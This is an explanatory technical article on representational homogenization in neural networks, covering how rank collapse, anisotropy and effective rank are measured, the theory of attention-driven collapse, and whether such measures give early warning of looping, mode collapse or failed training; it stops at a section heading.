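# Is representational homogenization a warning sign of degraded or collapsed model behaviour?

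## What representational homogenization is and how it is measured

Representational homogenization is any process that makes a specified set of vectors inside a neural network more alike or confines them to fewer directions. At every layer, the network turns each input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector, or arrow, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. When the vectors for different inputs point in nearly the same direction, later layers may have less information for telling those inputs apart. Researchers have therefore suspected that homogenization causes, or at least is a warning sign of, several kinds of bad behaviour, including repetitive text, answers that are all alike and training runs that never recover.

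Representational homogenization could plausibly be a warning sign of degraded behaviour, but this is hard to test. Some homogenization is an intended result of training. For example, a classifier is meant to map a thousand photographs of cats to nearly the same point. Researchers also use the word "collapse" for several different geometric states, measure them on different sets of vectors, and use different formulas for measures with the same name. As a result, two papers can report opposite trends in "the rank of the representations" and both be right.

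### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each. A text of $n$ tokens becomes an $n \times d$ matrix $X$ with one row per token. The model passes this matrix through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens by replacing each row with a weighted average of linearly transformed rows. One attention head computes $PXW$, where $W$ holds learned weights and each row of $P$ consists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The second, a feed-forward network, then transforms each token's vector separately.

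Residual connections, or skip connections, add the input of each of the two parts to its output. The attention step therefore yields $X + PXW$ instead of $PXW$, which keeps the original vectors alongside the averages. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, takes hidden states from this running sum after one attention update and one feed-forward update.

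The unembedding matrix comes after the model's last layer and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row with the last hidden state to get a score for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The output entropy is the entropy of these probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. It is near zero when the model puts almost all the probability on one next token and large when it spreads the probability over many.

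The final hidden state of the last token therefore determines the model's prediction of the next token, so two prompts that produce identical final states also produce identical predictions. Similar final states do not necessarily produce similar predictions, as an example below shows.

### Rank collapse, anisotropy and neural collapse

Rank collapse happens when the token vectors within one sequence converge onto a single direction as depth increases. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows, so a fully collapsed matrix has rank one. In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) measured the distance from this state by the size of a residual, $\mathrm{res}(X) = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top$, where $x$ is the single vector that leaves the smallest remainder when subtracted from every row. They proved that in a network built only from attention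 layers, with weights that are not too large, the residual shrinks doubly exponentially with depth, because attention repeatedly replaces vectors with averages. Skip connections can prevent this. The theorem covers only attention-only networks, which nobody deploys, so whether anything like rank collapse happens in practice is an empirical question.

Anisotropy is the uneven use of directions in the representation space. It is usually measured on vectors from many different texts. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, sampled words at random from different contexts and averaged the cosine similarity of their hidden states, which measures how closely two vectors align. The average is near zero when the vectors point in many different directions and near one when they all lie in a narrow cone. The term describes how the vectors are distributed, whatever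 the cause, and a model can be strongly anisotropic at one layer and much less so at the next.

Neural collapse occurs late in the training of classifiers. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes it in networks that continue training after they have stopped making errors on their training data. The last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards their class mean, the first of four properties that define neural collapse, while the class means spread out symmetrically. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls neural collapse structured and often beneficial, and distinguishes it from model collapse, the degradation of models that developers train repeatedly on text from earlier models.

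### Which vectors a study compares

Whether representations have homogenized depends on which representations are compared. Suppose two prompts have two tokens each, and each token is represented by a two-dimensional vector. If both tokens of prompt A have the vector (1,0) and both tokens of prompt B have (0,1), each prompt has collapsed to a single vector, but the vectors of the two prompts are orthogonal. If both prompts instead have the token vectors (1,0) and (0,1), in that order, the tokens within each prompt differ, but the last tokens of the two prompts are identical. In either case, a researcher who compares only tokens within prompts and one who compares only last tokens across prompts would reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

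Studies differ in which set of vectors they measure. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt entropy" for the token vectors within a single prompt and "dataset entropy" for the average vectors of many prompts, one per prompt. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) uses the last-token vector from each of 15,000 text sequences, because this vector determines the next-token prediction and draws on the whole preceding context.

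Other studies examine the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of hidden states. These rows are weights that stay the same for every input, so they describe the model's output vocabulary, not its response to any text. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank, a count of the directions in real use, of both the unembedding matrix and the last-token hidden states in 108 small language models. The two ranks showed little correlation, and batch size changed the first considerably but the second hardly at all, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other.

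A fourth possibility is a set of answers to one prompt. The researcher samples, say, fifty answers, represents each by one vector, and measures how far apart the vectors lie. Of the four sets, this is the closest to output diversity in the everyday sense. The vectors for a single prompt's answers can move closer together while the vectors for different prompts stay well separated.

Ethayarajh found that similarity diverged between two sets of words in the upper layers of BERT, a language model from 2018. Randomly chosen words generally became more similar to each other, while words from the same sentence became less similar relative to that rising baseline. Ethayarajh subtracts the baseline from the same-sentence figure, so the result concerns excess similarity, not raw similarity. The subtraction is sensible because a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of one word would be low if two unrelated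 words in the same layer averaged 0.99.

### Cosine similarity and the effect of centring

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by their lengths:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

It equals 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. To summarize a set, researchers average it over all pairs. The centred version first subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the set from every vector:

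$$\cos_c(x,y) = \frac{(x-\mu)\cdot(y-\mu)}{\|x-\mu\|\,\|y-\mu\|}.$$

The two can disagree completely. For example, the vectors (10,1,0), (10,−1,0), (10,0,1) and (10,0,−1) each have squared length 101. The first two have a dot product of 99 and a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, and so do the last two. The other four pairs have a dot product of 100 and a cosine of about 0.99. By raw cosine, this set looks almost completely collapsed.

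The mean of the four vectors is (10,0,0). Subtracting it changes only the point from which the vectors are measured, and gives (0,1,0), (0,−1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,0,−1). Two pairs now have a cosine of −1 and four pairs have a cosine of 0, so the average is −1/3. The centred vectors are spread equally along two directions.

A model can also make opposite predictions from these vectors despite their high raw cosine. Suppose an unembedding matrix has just two rows, (0,5,0) and (0,−5,0). The hidden state (10,1,0) yields scores of 5 and −5, so the model assigns nearly all probability to the first token. The state (10,−1,0) yields −5 and 5, so nearly all probability goes to the second. The two states have a cosine of 0.98, but the large component they share doesn't affect the scores because both rows have a zero in that position.

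Something like this shared component is common in real transformers. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) models a hidden state as $h = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\mu$ is a vector common to the whole layer and $\sigma\epsilon$ is noise specific to the token, and notes that random pairs often have cosines above 0.5. Under this model, averaging a text's token vectors, as some studies do to represent the text, keeps $\mu$ intact but shrinks the noise, so longer texts look more alike whatever they contain. If single tokens have an average cosine of 0.5, the cosine rises to about 0.91 for averages over 10 independent tokens and about 0.99 for averages over 100. An apparent collapse in long outputs may therefore be an effect of length.

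Whether an average cosine is high also depends on the dimension of the space. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, 95 per cent of the cosines between them fall below roughly 0.03. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares the average cosines of typical transformers with such distributions and finds that they fall far outside the random range. A raw average of 0.5 is therefore evidence of anisotropy, but it is poor evidence that the model has lost the differences between inputs.

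### Counting the directions in use

Cosines compare vectors in pairs, while the other family of measures counts the directions that the whole set spans. When $N$ vectors are stacked into a matrix, its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ give the extent of the set along each of its principal directions. The ordinary rank counts the singular values above zero, which is useless for real data because noise makes nearly all of them positive.

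In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded count from signal processing. Divide the singular values by their sum to get proportions $p_i$, take the entropy, and exponentiate:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If $k$ directions carry equal shares and the rest carry nothing, the result is exactly $k$, so it is 1 when a single direction carries everything. Multiplying all vectors by a constant or rotating them does not change the result. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applied this formula to vision models that learn without labels, and the measure is still called by the name the paper gave it.

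The name "RankMe" refers to more than one formula. Garrido and colleagues normalize the singular values directly and do not subtract the mean. Li and colleagues assume centred vectors and use the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal directions and are proportional to the squares of the centred singular values. Squaring increases the relative gap between large and small values. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 normalized directly give proportions of 0.75 and 0.25, an entropy of 0.562 and an effective rank of 1.75. If they are squared first, the proportions become 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank drops to 1.38. A reader who found 1.75 in one paper and 1.38 in another might mistake this difference in convention for a contraction.

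The participation ratio works from the same variances:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio also equals $k$ when $k$ directions have equal variance, but the largest directions dominate it. For singular values 3 and 1, it is 100/82, or 1.22. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, recommend reporting it alongside effective rank because effective rank responds more to the long tail of small directions. If one direction has variance 100 and a hundred others have variance 1 each, effective rank is about 89 when computed from singular values and exactly 20 when computed from variances, while the participation ratio is about 4. All three numbers correctly describe the same vectors, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "the" dimension.

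Centring matters here as much as it does for cosines. For the four vectors of the earlier example:

| Measure | Vectors as given | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.99 | −0.33 |
| Effective rank, singular values normalized directly | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Effective rank, singular values squared first | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 | 2.00 |

A fourth measure, α-ReQ, describes how fast the variances fall off. It assumes a power law,

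$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

and estimates $\alpha$ as the downward slope of a straight line through the points $(\log i, \log \lambda_i)$. With $\alpha = 0$ all directions have equal variance. With $\alpha = 1$ the second has half the variance of the first, the third a third, and so on. A larger $\alpha$ means stronger concentration. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, in *α-ReQ*, found in vision models that the best representations had values close to 1 and that both higher and lower values went with worse generalization. If that is right, more spread is not always better, and a warning threshold might need two sides.

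The slope has a practical weakness, because it depends on which stretch of the spectrum one fits, as Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) point out in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*. They skip the first few eigenvalues and the last tenth. Effective rank has a different weakness, because it tends to grow with the width of the network. Arputharaj and colleagues compared 260 vision models and correlated RankMe with classification accuracy. On a set of satellite images, the correlation was +0.42, but it became −0.55 when they divided RankMe by the number of dimensions. Garrido and colleagues had already advised using RankMe only to compare different runs of one training method.

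The number of sampled inputs matters too. A set of twenty vectors cannot occupy more than twenty directions, so a short prompt has a low ceiling whatever the state of the model. The bias persists well beyond this hard limit. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate rule for the participation ratio. With $P$ inputs, $Q$ neurons and a true value $\gamma$, the naive estimate satisfies

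$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

on average, under assumptions that include large $P$, $Q$ and $\gamma$. If the true value is 100 and a researcher uses 100 inputs with very many neurons, the estimate comes out near 50. They also give a corrected estimator, but studies that use the plain formula with different sample sizes are not comparable.

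Some researchers instead measure intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set, which they estimate from distances between near neighbours. Correlation dimension, which is useful for studying repetition, is a related measure. Points along a curve that winds through fifty directions can have an effective rank near fifty but an intrinsic dimension of one. In the comparison by Arputharaj and colleagues, higher accuracy went with lower intrinsic dimension and tended to go with higher RankMe.

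None of these measures captures what the directions encode. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, demonstrates this with small vision networks trained on synthetic images whose underlying factors were known. At each checkpoint, he tested how well a simple readout recovered those factors. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, recovery fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. Effective rank rose over the same period, so a monitor set to flag a drop in effective rank would have missed the decline.

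### The failures in question

"Degraded behaviour" is too vague to predict, so it helps to define more specific terms. Looping means that a model keeps repeating the same token or passage and never moves on, unlike a song that returns to its chorus between verses. Mode collapse means that a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the answers it could or should give, as when a request for a random number between one and ten nearly always produces seven. Output diversity is how much several outputs for the same prompt differ in wording, meaning or strategy. Losing it is a failure only where variety has value, which is not the case for a question about the capital of France.

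Unreliable reasoning covers wrong answers and broken chains of argument on problems the model can solve at least some of the time. Failed training covers runs in which the loss diverges, the reward stops improving or falls, or the network stops being able to learn. Warning time is measured in tokens for looping, which happens within one response, and in training steps for training failures, which develop over thousands of updates.

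Many claims about lost diversity concern post-training, the stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on instructions paired with example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers for which people have chosen the one they prefer. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using an earlier version of the model as a reference. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model generate its own answers and rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as a correct numerical result or a program that passes its tests.

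A common way to examine reasoning after such training is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. Li and colleagues generate $N$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and average

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

over problems. The fraction is the chance that a random draw of $k$ answers contains no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half.

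Pass@k is most informative when compared across values of $k$. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 and pass@32 are both 50 per cent. Another model solves every problem one time in ten, so its pass@1 is only 10 per cent but its pass@32 is about 97 per cent. The first model is far more reliable for someone who asks once, while the second produces a wider range of useful attempts. Training that moves a model from the second pattern towards the first raises its pass@1 but lowers its pass@32. If a geometric measure contracts during that training, the contraction could fairly count as a sign of either change.

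### What a warning sign must do

A measure is useful as a warning only if it changes before the failure becomes visible, produces no false alarms in healthy models, and adds information beyond what loss and output entropy already provide. A difference between healthy and failed models is not enough on its own. The measure does not need to cause the failure.

Timing is easy to overlook because good detection looks so much like good prediction. Detection is usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed response gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen sound one. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) includes a baseline on the language model Apertus that relies on the cap on response length. Its AUROC was 0.9999, but its early-warning rate was zero, because a response that has reached the cap has already gone wrong. Output entropy over a sliding window reached the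 same AUROC with an early-warning rate of about 4 per cent. A test of early warning therefore has to measure lead time, the time between the signal crossing its alarm threshold and the failure becoming visible. Researchers have to fix that threshold in advance, because with hindsight almost any fluctuation in a curve can look like a warning.

False alarms are also a problem, especially when failures are rare. If one run in a hundred fails, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of failures but also fires in 5 per cent of healthy runs, only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real. Healthy learning often involves concentration. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports that output entropy dropped in several reinforcement learning runs with language-model agents that were doing well. In one run, it reached 0.04 just before results jumped from 28 to 59 per cent. An entropy alarm would have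 stopped that run before the improvement. A geometric alarm can be wrong in the same way, since learning a task can also mean discarding differences that do not matter to it.

The comparison with signals that need less computation is probably the most demanding of the three. Training already produces the loss, and output entropy follows from probabilities the model has already computed. Effective rank requires stored hidden states and a matrix decomposition, plus the choices about vectors, centring and normalization described above. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, calls per-token entropy the single most predictive panel on the dashboard. It advises treating a steady slide from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of impending mode collapse, and says its set of simple signals typically gives 30 to 100 training steps of warning before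 the reward curve breaks. These are rules of thumb, not results from a controlled trial, but a rank measure should improve on them, because one that falls at the same moment as entropy takes more computation and adds no information.

Geometric measures of a model's hidden states would be most valuable when the usual signals look fine. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) defines silent collapse as internal contraction while loss, perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) and accuracy hold steady or improve. But one of the two precursors the paper relies on is a fall in the entropy of the model's predictions, so researchers would still have to show that measuring hidden states adds information that entropy doesn't provide.

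## Theory of rank collapse and its experimental tests

Rank collapse starts from the averaging in attention, because averages of the same few vectors lie closer together than the vectors themselves. Two tokens are enough to show this. Suppose the attention weights are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the first token takes 80 per cent of its new vector from itself and 20 per cent from the second. Leave out the learned weights $W$, start from two perpendicular vectors, and apply $P$ repeatedly:

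| Layers applied | Token 1 | Token 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.74 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) | 0.96 |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.62, 0.38) | 0.99 |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two vectors by 0.4, which is the gap between the two entries in the first column of $P$. If the two rows of $P$ were identical, the vectors would become equal after one layer.

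With a fixed $P$, the difference shrinks exponentially. In real attention it can shrink much faster, because the model computes $P$ from the tokens. It derives a query vector and a key vector from each token, scores how well each query matches each key, and turns the scores into the weights in $P$. As the tokens become more alike, so do their queries, which makes the rows of $P$ more alike. Averaging then removes a larger share of the remaining difference.

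Dong and colleagues turned this feedback into a bound. For one attention head in one layer,

$$\|\mathrm{res}(X')\| \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\,\|\mathrm{res}(X)\|^3,$$

where $X'$ is the layer's output, $d_{qk}$ is the dimension of the queries and keys, and $\beta$ limits the combined size of the query, key and value weights (the value weights are the $W$ that transforms the averaged vectors). For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each, let $r_0$ and $r_L$ be the size of the residual before the first layer and after the last, and write $c = 4\beta H/\sqrt{d_{qk}}$. The bound becomes

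$$r_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\; r_0^{\,3^L}.$$

The decay is called "doubly exponential" because the exponent $3^L$ itself grows exponentially with depth. If $c$ is 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two, and less than a hundred-millionth after three.

Cubing also enlarges numbers above one, so the theorem guarantees collapse only for inputs whose residual is already small, and only when $4\beta H < \sqrt{d_{qk}}$. Dong and colleagues found this condition pessimistic. They removed the skip connections from three language models (BERT, Albert and XLNet) and ran them on passages from Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed rapidly, with both random and trained weights. But removing the skip connections breaks a trained network, because its later layers then receive inputs unlike any they saw in training. The test shows how attention behaves without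 skip connections to counteract it.

### What residual connections and feed-forward layers change

With skip connections, information can bypass any layer, so the output becomes a sum over paths, each passing through some attention layers and skipping the others. A network with twelve single-head layers has one path through all twelve, 66 paths through exactly two, and one path through none, which delivers the input unchanged. Only the long paths collapse. Dong and colleagues also isolated paths in small trained transformers and found that those through a single layer carried most of the predictive power. On a memorization task, these single-layer paths reached an accuracy above 0.8, while long paths did little better than guessing.

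Dong and colleagues proved that, with skip connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep the residual from shrinking. The simplest is to set all value weights to zero, so that attention does nothing. The proof shows that collapse is avoidable, but not that a given network avoids it.

With a skip connection, whether the tokens in the two-token example align depends on the value weights. If these weights leave vectors unchanged, a layer computes $X + PX$, which doubles the component the tokens share and multiplies their difference by 1.4. Each layer therefore multiplies the ratio of the difference to the shared component by 0.7, compared with 0.4 without the skip connection, so the tokens still align, but more slowly. If the value weights instead multiply every vector by −0.5, the layer computes $X - 0.5PX$, which halves the shared component and multiplies the difference by 0.8. The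 tokens then move apart in angle, although the averaging matrix is the same.

Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, proved a general version of this for a simplified transformer that repeats the same attention matrix and weights at every layer. Whether tokens align depends on the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights. In some cases the tokens end up at different points on one line, some on opposite sides of the origin. The rank has then collapsed to one, but a later layer could still distinguish the tokens. In their measurements of trained models, tokens became more alike with depth in several image models trained on the large ImageNet dataset and less alike in a small one trained on CIFAR. In a BERT-style language model, token similarity rose and fell with depth.

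Feed-forward layers transform each token separately, so they cannot average tokens together. They can push two nearly equal vectors apart, increasing the distance between them by at most some factor $\lambda$. This replaces $4\beta H$ in the theorem with $4\beta H\lambda$, which can slow the collapse or remove the guarantee that it happens. However, a large $\lambda$ also magnifies small disturbances in the input.

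Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that real transformers do not need feed-forward layers to avoid rank collapse. He proves that for almost every rank-deficient input, adding the attention output to the input raises the rank. He argues that feed-forward layers are instead needed to create directions that attention cannot reach by mixing existing vectors. However, the proof concerns exact rank, which counts every direction with a non-zero share, however small. Tokens with pairwise cosines of 0.999 can still have full exact rank, so the theorem rules out perfect collapse but not a state so close to it that the network cannot learn.

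Researchers disagree about how layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, affects rank collapse. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role, while Cirrincione argued that it preserves rank exactly under mild conditions. According to *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed that attention with layer normalization can settle at any rank from one to full. These results conflict less than their wording suggests, because some concern the rank after one step and others the state after many.

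### Why collapse stops training

The theory predicts that rank collapse harms the training of the query and key weights, which determine how much attention each token gets. Training uses a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss. If all tokens in a sequence have the same vector, any weighted average of them is that same vector. Changing how attention is distributed then doesn't change the output, so the query and key weights receive a gradient of zero.

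Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, proved this for networks at initialization, when the weights are random. They assumed that each token attends equally to all tokens, which becomes exact as the queries and keys grow very wide. If the tokens are Gaussian and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the expected squared gradient for the query weights is proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$. At a correlation of 0.9, this is one per cent of its value at zero correlation. The gradient for the value weights grows over the same range, so collapse shrinks the gradient in only part of the attention layer.

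Noci and colleagues also found that ordinary skip connections are not enough to keep tokens distinct in very deep networks. Suppose each layer multiplies the attention output by $\alpha$ before adding it to the input. Under uniform attention, this does not change the differences between tokens, but it multiplies the expected squared length of their shared component by $1+\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 1$, twelve layers increase that squared length 4,096 times relative to the differences. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, the factor is $(1+1/12)^{12}$, or about 2.6, and it stays below $e \approx 2.72$ at any depth. Tokens therefore remain distinct under this scaling even in the limit of infinite depth, whereas a constant $\alpha$ leads to perfect alignment.

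This does not contradict Dovonon and colleagues. Random weights have no systematic tendency to cancel the shared component, but trained weights may have one.

Noci and colleagues tested the remedy on German–English translation with six-layer encoders and decoders, scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Plain stochastic gradient descent reached 31.4 with the standard design and 32.8 with scaled residual branches and no normalization layers. Adding a multiplier inside the attention scores to control the size of the query and key gradients raised the score to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 reached with Adam, the usual optimizer. Most of the gain came from the multiplier, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the claim about gradients than for a claim about token alignment.

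The theory implies that rank collapse makes a network train badly. It doesn't cover networks that reach a low loss in training and later produce repetitive output.

Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues studied such training failures in larger language models. Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, work with the "post-norm" design, which applies layer normalization after adding the skip connection. Every gradient must then pass back through every normalization step. They proved that one such step multiplies the gradient by at most

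$$\frac{\|\gamma\|_\infty}{\sigma(z)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the learned scale of the normalization and $\sigma(z)$ the standard deviation of the hidden state that enters it. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, each step at least halves the gradient. A twelve-layer transformer has 24 such steps, enough to shrink it about 17 million times unless the other operations compensate.

In a twelve-layer model with a high learning rate, the variance of the hidden states and token alignment (the average cosine between tokens) rose together early in training, and the run diverged. When Trochelmann and colleagues multiplied the residual branches by a factor as small as 1/24, both trends reversed before the model diverged. The link between alignment and vanishing gradients therefore rests partly on a theorem that large variance permits the gradient to shrink, and partly on the observation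 that high alignment accompanies large variance. Because the intervention changed variance and alignment at the same time, it cannot show which drives the other.

Variance is an alternative warning sign to alignment here. The two rise at about the same time, and layer normalization already computes the variance, so tracking it takes little extra computation. Trochelmann and colleagues penalized variance rather than alignment during training. At a high learning rate, a 96-layer model diverged late in the run without this penalty but not with it. Their full method also reached a perplexity of 19.1 in a 48-layer model, compared with 24.8 for the ordinary post-norm design and 19.8 for the best competing method.

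### An attempt to repair a collapsed network

If low rank stops a network from learning, adding a loss term that rewards higher rank might repair it. Hofmann and Mäder (2026) tested this in *Force without transmission*, using language models with 12 or 24 layers and 9 to 11 million parameters. They trained each model normally for 1,500 steps, then gradually scaled down its skip connections, reaching a multiplier of 0.02 at step 3,000. They tracked the stable rank of the last layer's centred token vectors (the total variance divided by the variance along the direction of greatest variance) and called a network collapsed when this fell below 1.5.

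The collapse removed nearly everything the networks had learned about context. Their loss was between 7.55 and 7.63 nats (units of natural logarithm), while a model that uses only each token's frequency would score 7.64. Attention had become almost uniform, as the theory assumes.

Hofmann and Mäder then continued training copies of each collapsed network under different treatments. Two of the loss terms, a "penalty" and a "hinge", reward higher rank. The penalty's gradient fades as the rank approaches one, while the hinge's gradient keeps a constant strength. A third term penalizes the cosine similarity between tokens.

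| Treatment | Rank recovered, main study | Rank recovered, new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Penalty on low rank | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Hinge on low rank | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Hinge, four times as strong | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Term on cosine similarity | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Skip connection gradually restored | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The hinge failed because of where the gradient arrived, not because it was too weak. Its gradient was about 9 per cent as large as that of the ordinary training loss, and 31 per cent at four times the strength. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, the query and key weights received a training gradient below $10^{-6}$ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. Noci and colleagues had derived this effect for random weights, and it has now been measured in trained networks. The hinge's gradient reached the first layers but faded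 towards the last, where the collapse completes. It raised the first layer's rank to between 8 and 9, but the middle layer's rank stayed below 3 because the layers in between averaged the new differences away.

Restoring the skip connection to full strength raised the gradient on the query and key weights by a factor of about ten million before any weights had changed. In most networks, the rank was still low at that point and recovered through the training that followed.

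Networks collapsed when the skip strength fell to 0.02 to 0.03. When Hofmann and Mäder gradually raised it again, the networks recovered only at values at least twelve times higher, and the 24-layer ones only at full strength. But when they reset the strength to 0.3 immediately, four of the five 24-layer networks in the main study recovered. None did when the reset came after 500 or more further steps in the collapsed state.

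These results are evidence against trying to improve a network by raising its rank directly. They do not prove that low rank is harmless, because identical token representations cut off the gradient. No loss term raised the last layer's rank, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if one had. It does show that rank can recover without performance fully recovering. All 42 networks whose rank recovered after a skip connection was restored ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy network, though part of that gap may reflect lost training time.

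Raising the learning rate can also cause low rank. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate of eight healthy networks by 16 for 200 updates, with skip connections intact. The rank fell below the collapse threshold within ten updates, but the gradient still reached the query and key weights, and all eight networks recovered their rank without treatment. Their loss nevertheless ended 0.86 to 1.04 nats above that of untouched copies, so monitoring only the rank would have wrongly suggested that the networks had fully recovered.

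The rank would also have given false alarms, since in 24 of 26 healthy control runs it fell below the collapse threshold during the first 160 steps and then rose back above it without intervention. The more elaborate gradient measurement did not predict recovery better than the loss did. In a test with predictions fixed beforehand, each classified eight of ten networks correctly, but after the learning-rate burst the excess loss predicted the order of recovery times much better (a correlation of 0.79) than the gradient measurement did (−0.10).

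The biggest limitation is that the collapse came from weakening skip connections to 2 per cent, which nobody does in practice. When Hofmann and Mäder left the connections intact and tried to force a collapse with extreme weight decay or oversized initial weights, none of 24 runs collapsed.

### Depth, length and attention to the first token

Long inputs pose a problem related to the rank collapse caused by depth. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. Rank collapse develops as layers accumulate, and the paper measures it by how far the last layer's token vectors lie from their mean. In representational collapse, the vectors of two identical final tokens become nearly the same as the text before them grows longer. A model in that state could not distinguish a long list ending in one "1" from a list ending in two.

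Rank collapse implies representational collapse, because two vectors that both lie within $\Delta/2$ of the mean lie within $\Delta$ of each other. The converse is false because the representations of the last two tokens can coincide while the rest of the sequence stays varied. A rank measure over the whole sequence could therefore show no collapse even though the model has lost a distinction it needs to predict the next token.

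Barbero and colleagues use this framework to explain why many attention heads in language models direct most of their attention to the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text that carries no meaning. This pattern is called an "attention sink". The first token's value vector, the part that attention passes on, tends to be very short, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. The skip connection then carries each token's old vector forward nearly unchanged. On this reading, a sink keeps tokens distinct by switching a head off, which limits mixing.

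They give three kinds of evidence. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt ("greatest" to "best") and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention rises with model size, from 46 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 78 per cent at 405 billion. They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text. Those with a context of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those with longer contexts developed many.

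These results fit the idea that sinks defend against over-mixing, but the removal test has the same weakness as deleting skip connections. Barbero and colleagues trained one model with the marker always in first position. When they removed the marker, the sinks disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The loss may have risen because of excessive mixing, or because the model had never seen input without the marker.

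Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, add that a token could also avoid mixing by attending only to itself. About 6 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 Medium and 10 per cent in Gemma 7B put much of their attention on the token itself. Protection against mixing therefore cannot by itself explain why sinks are so much more common. They argue that sinks are more common because they usually need smaller weights, which training favours, and because a sink can reduce a head's output to nothing when that output would not be useful.

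### Trained models with their residual connections intact

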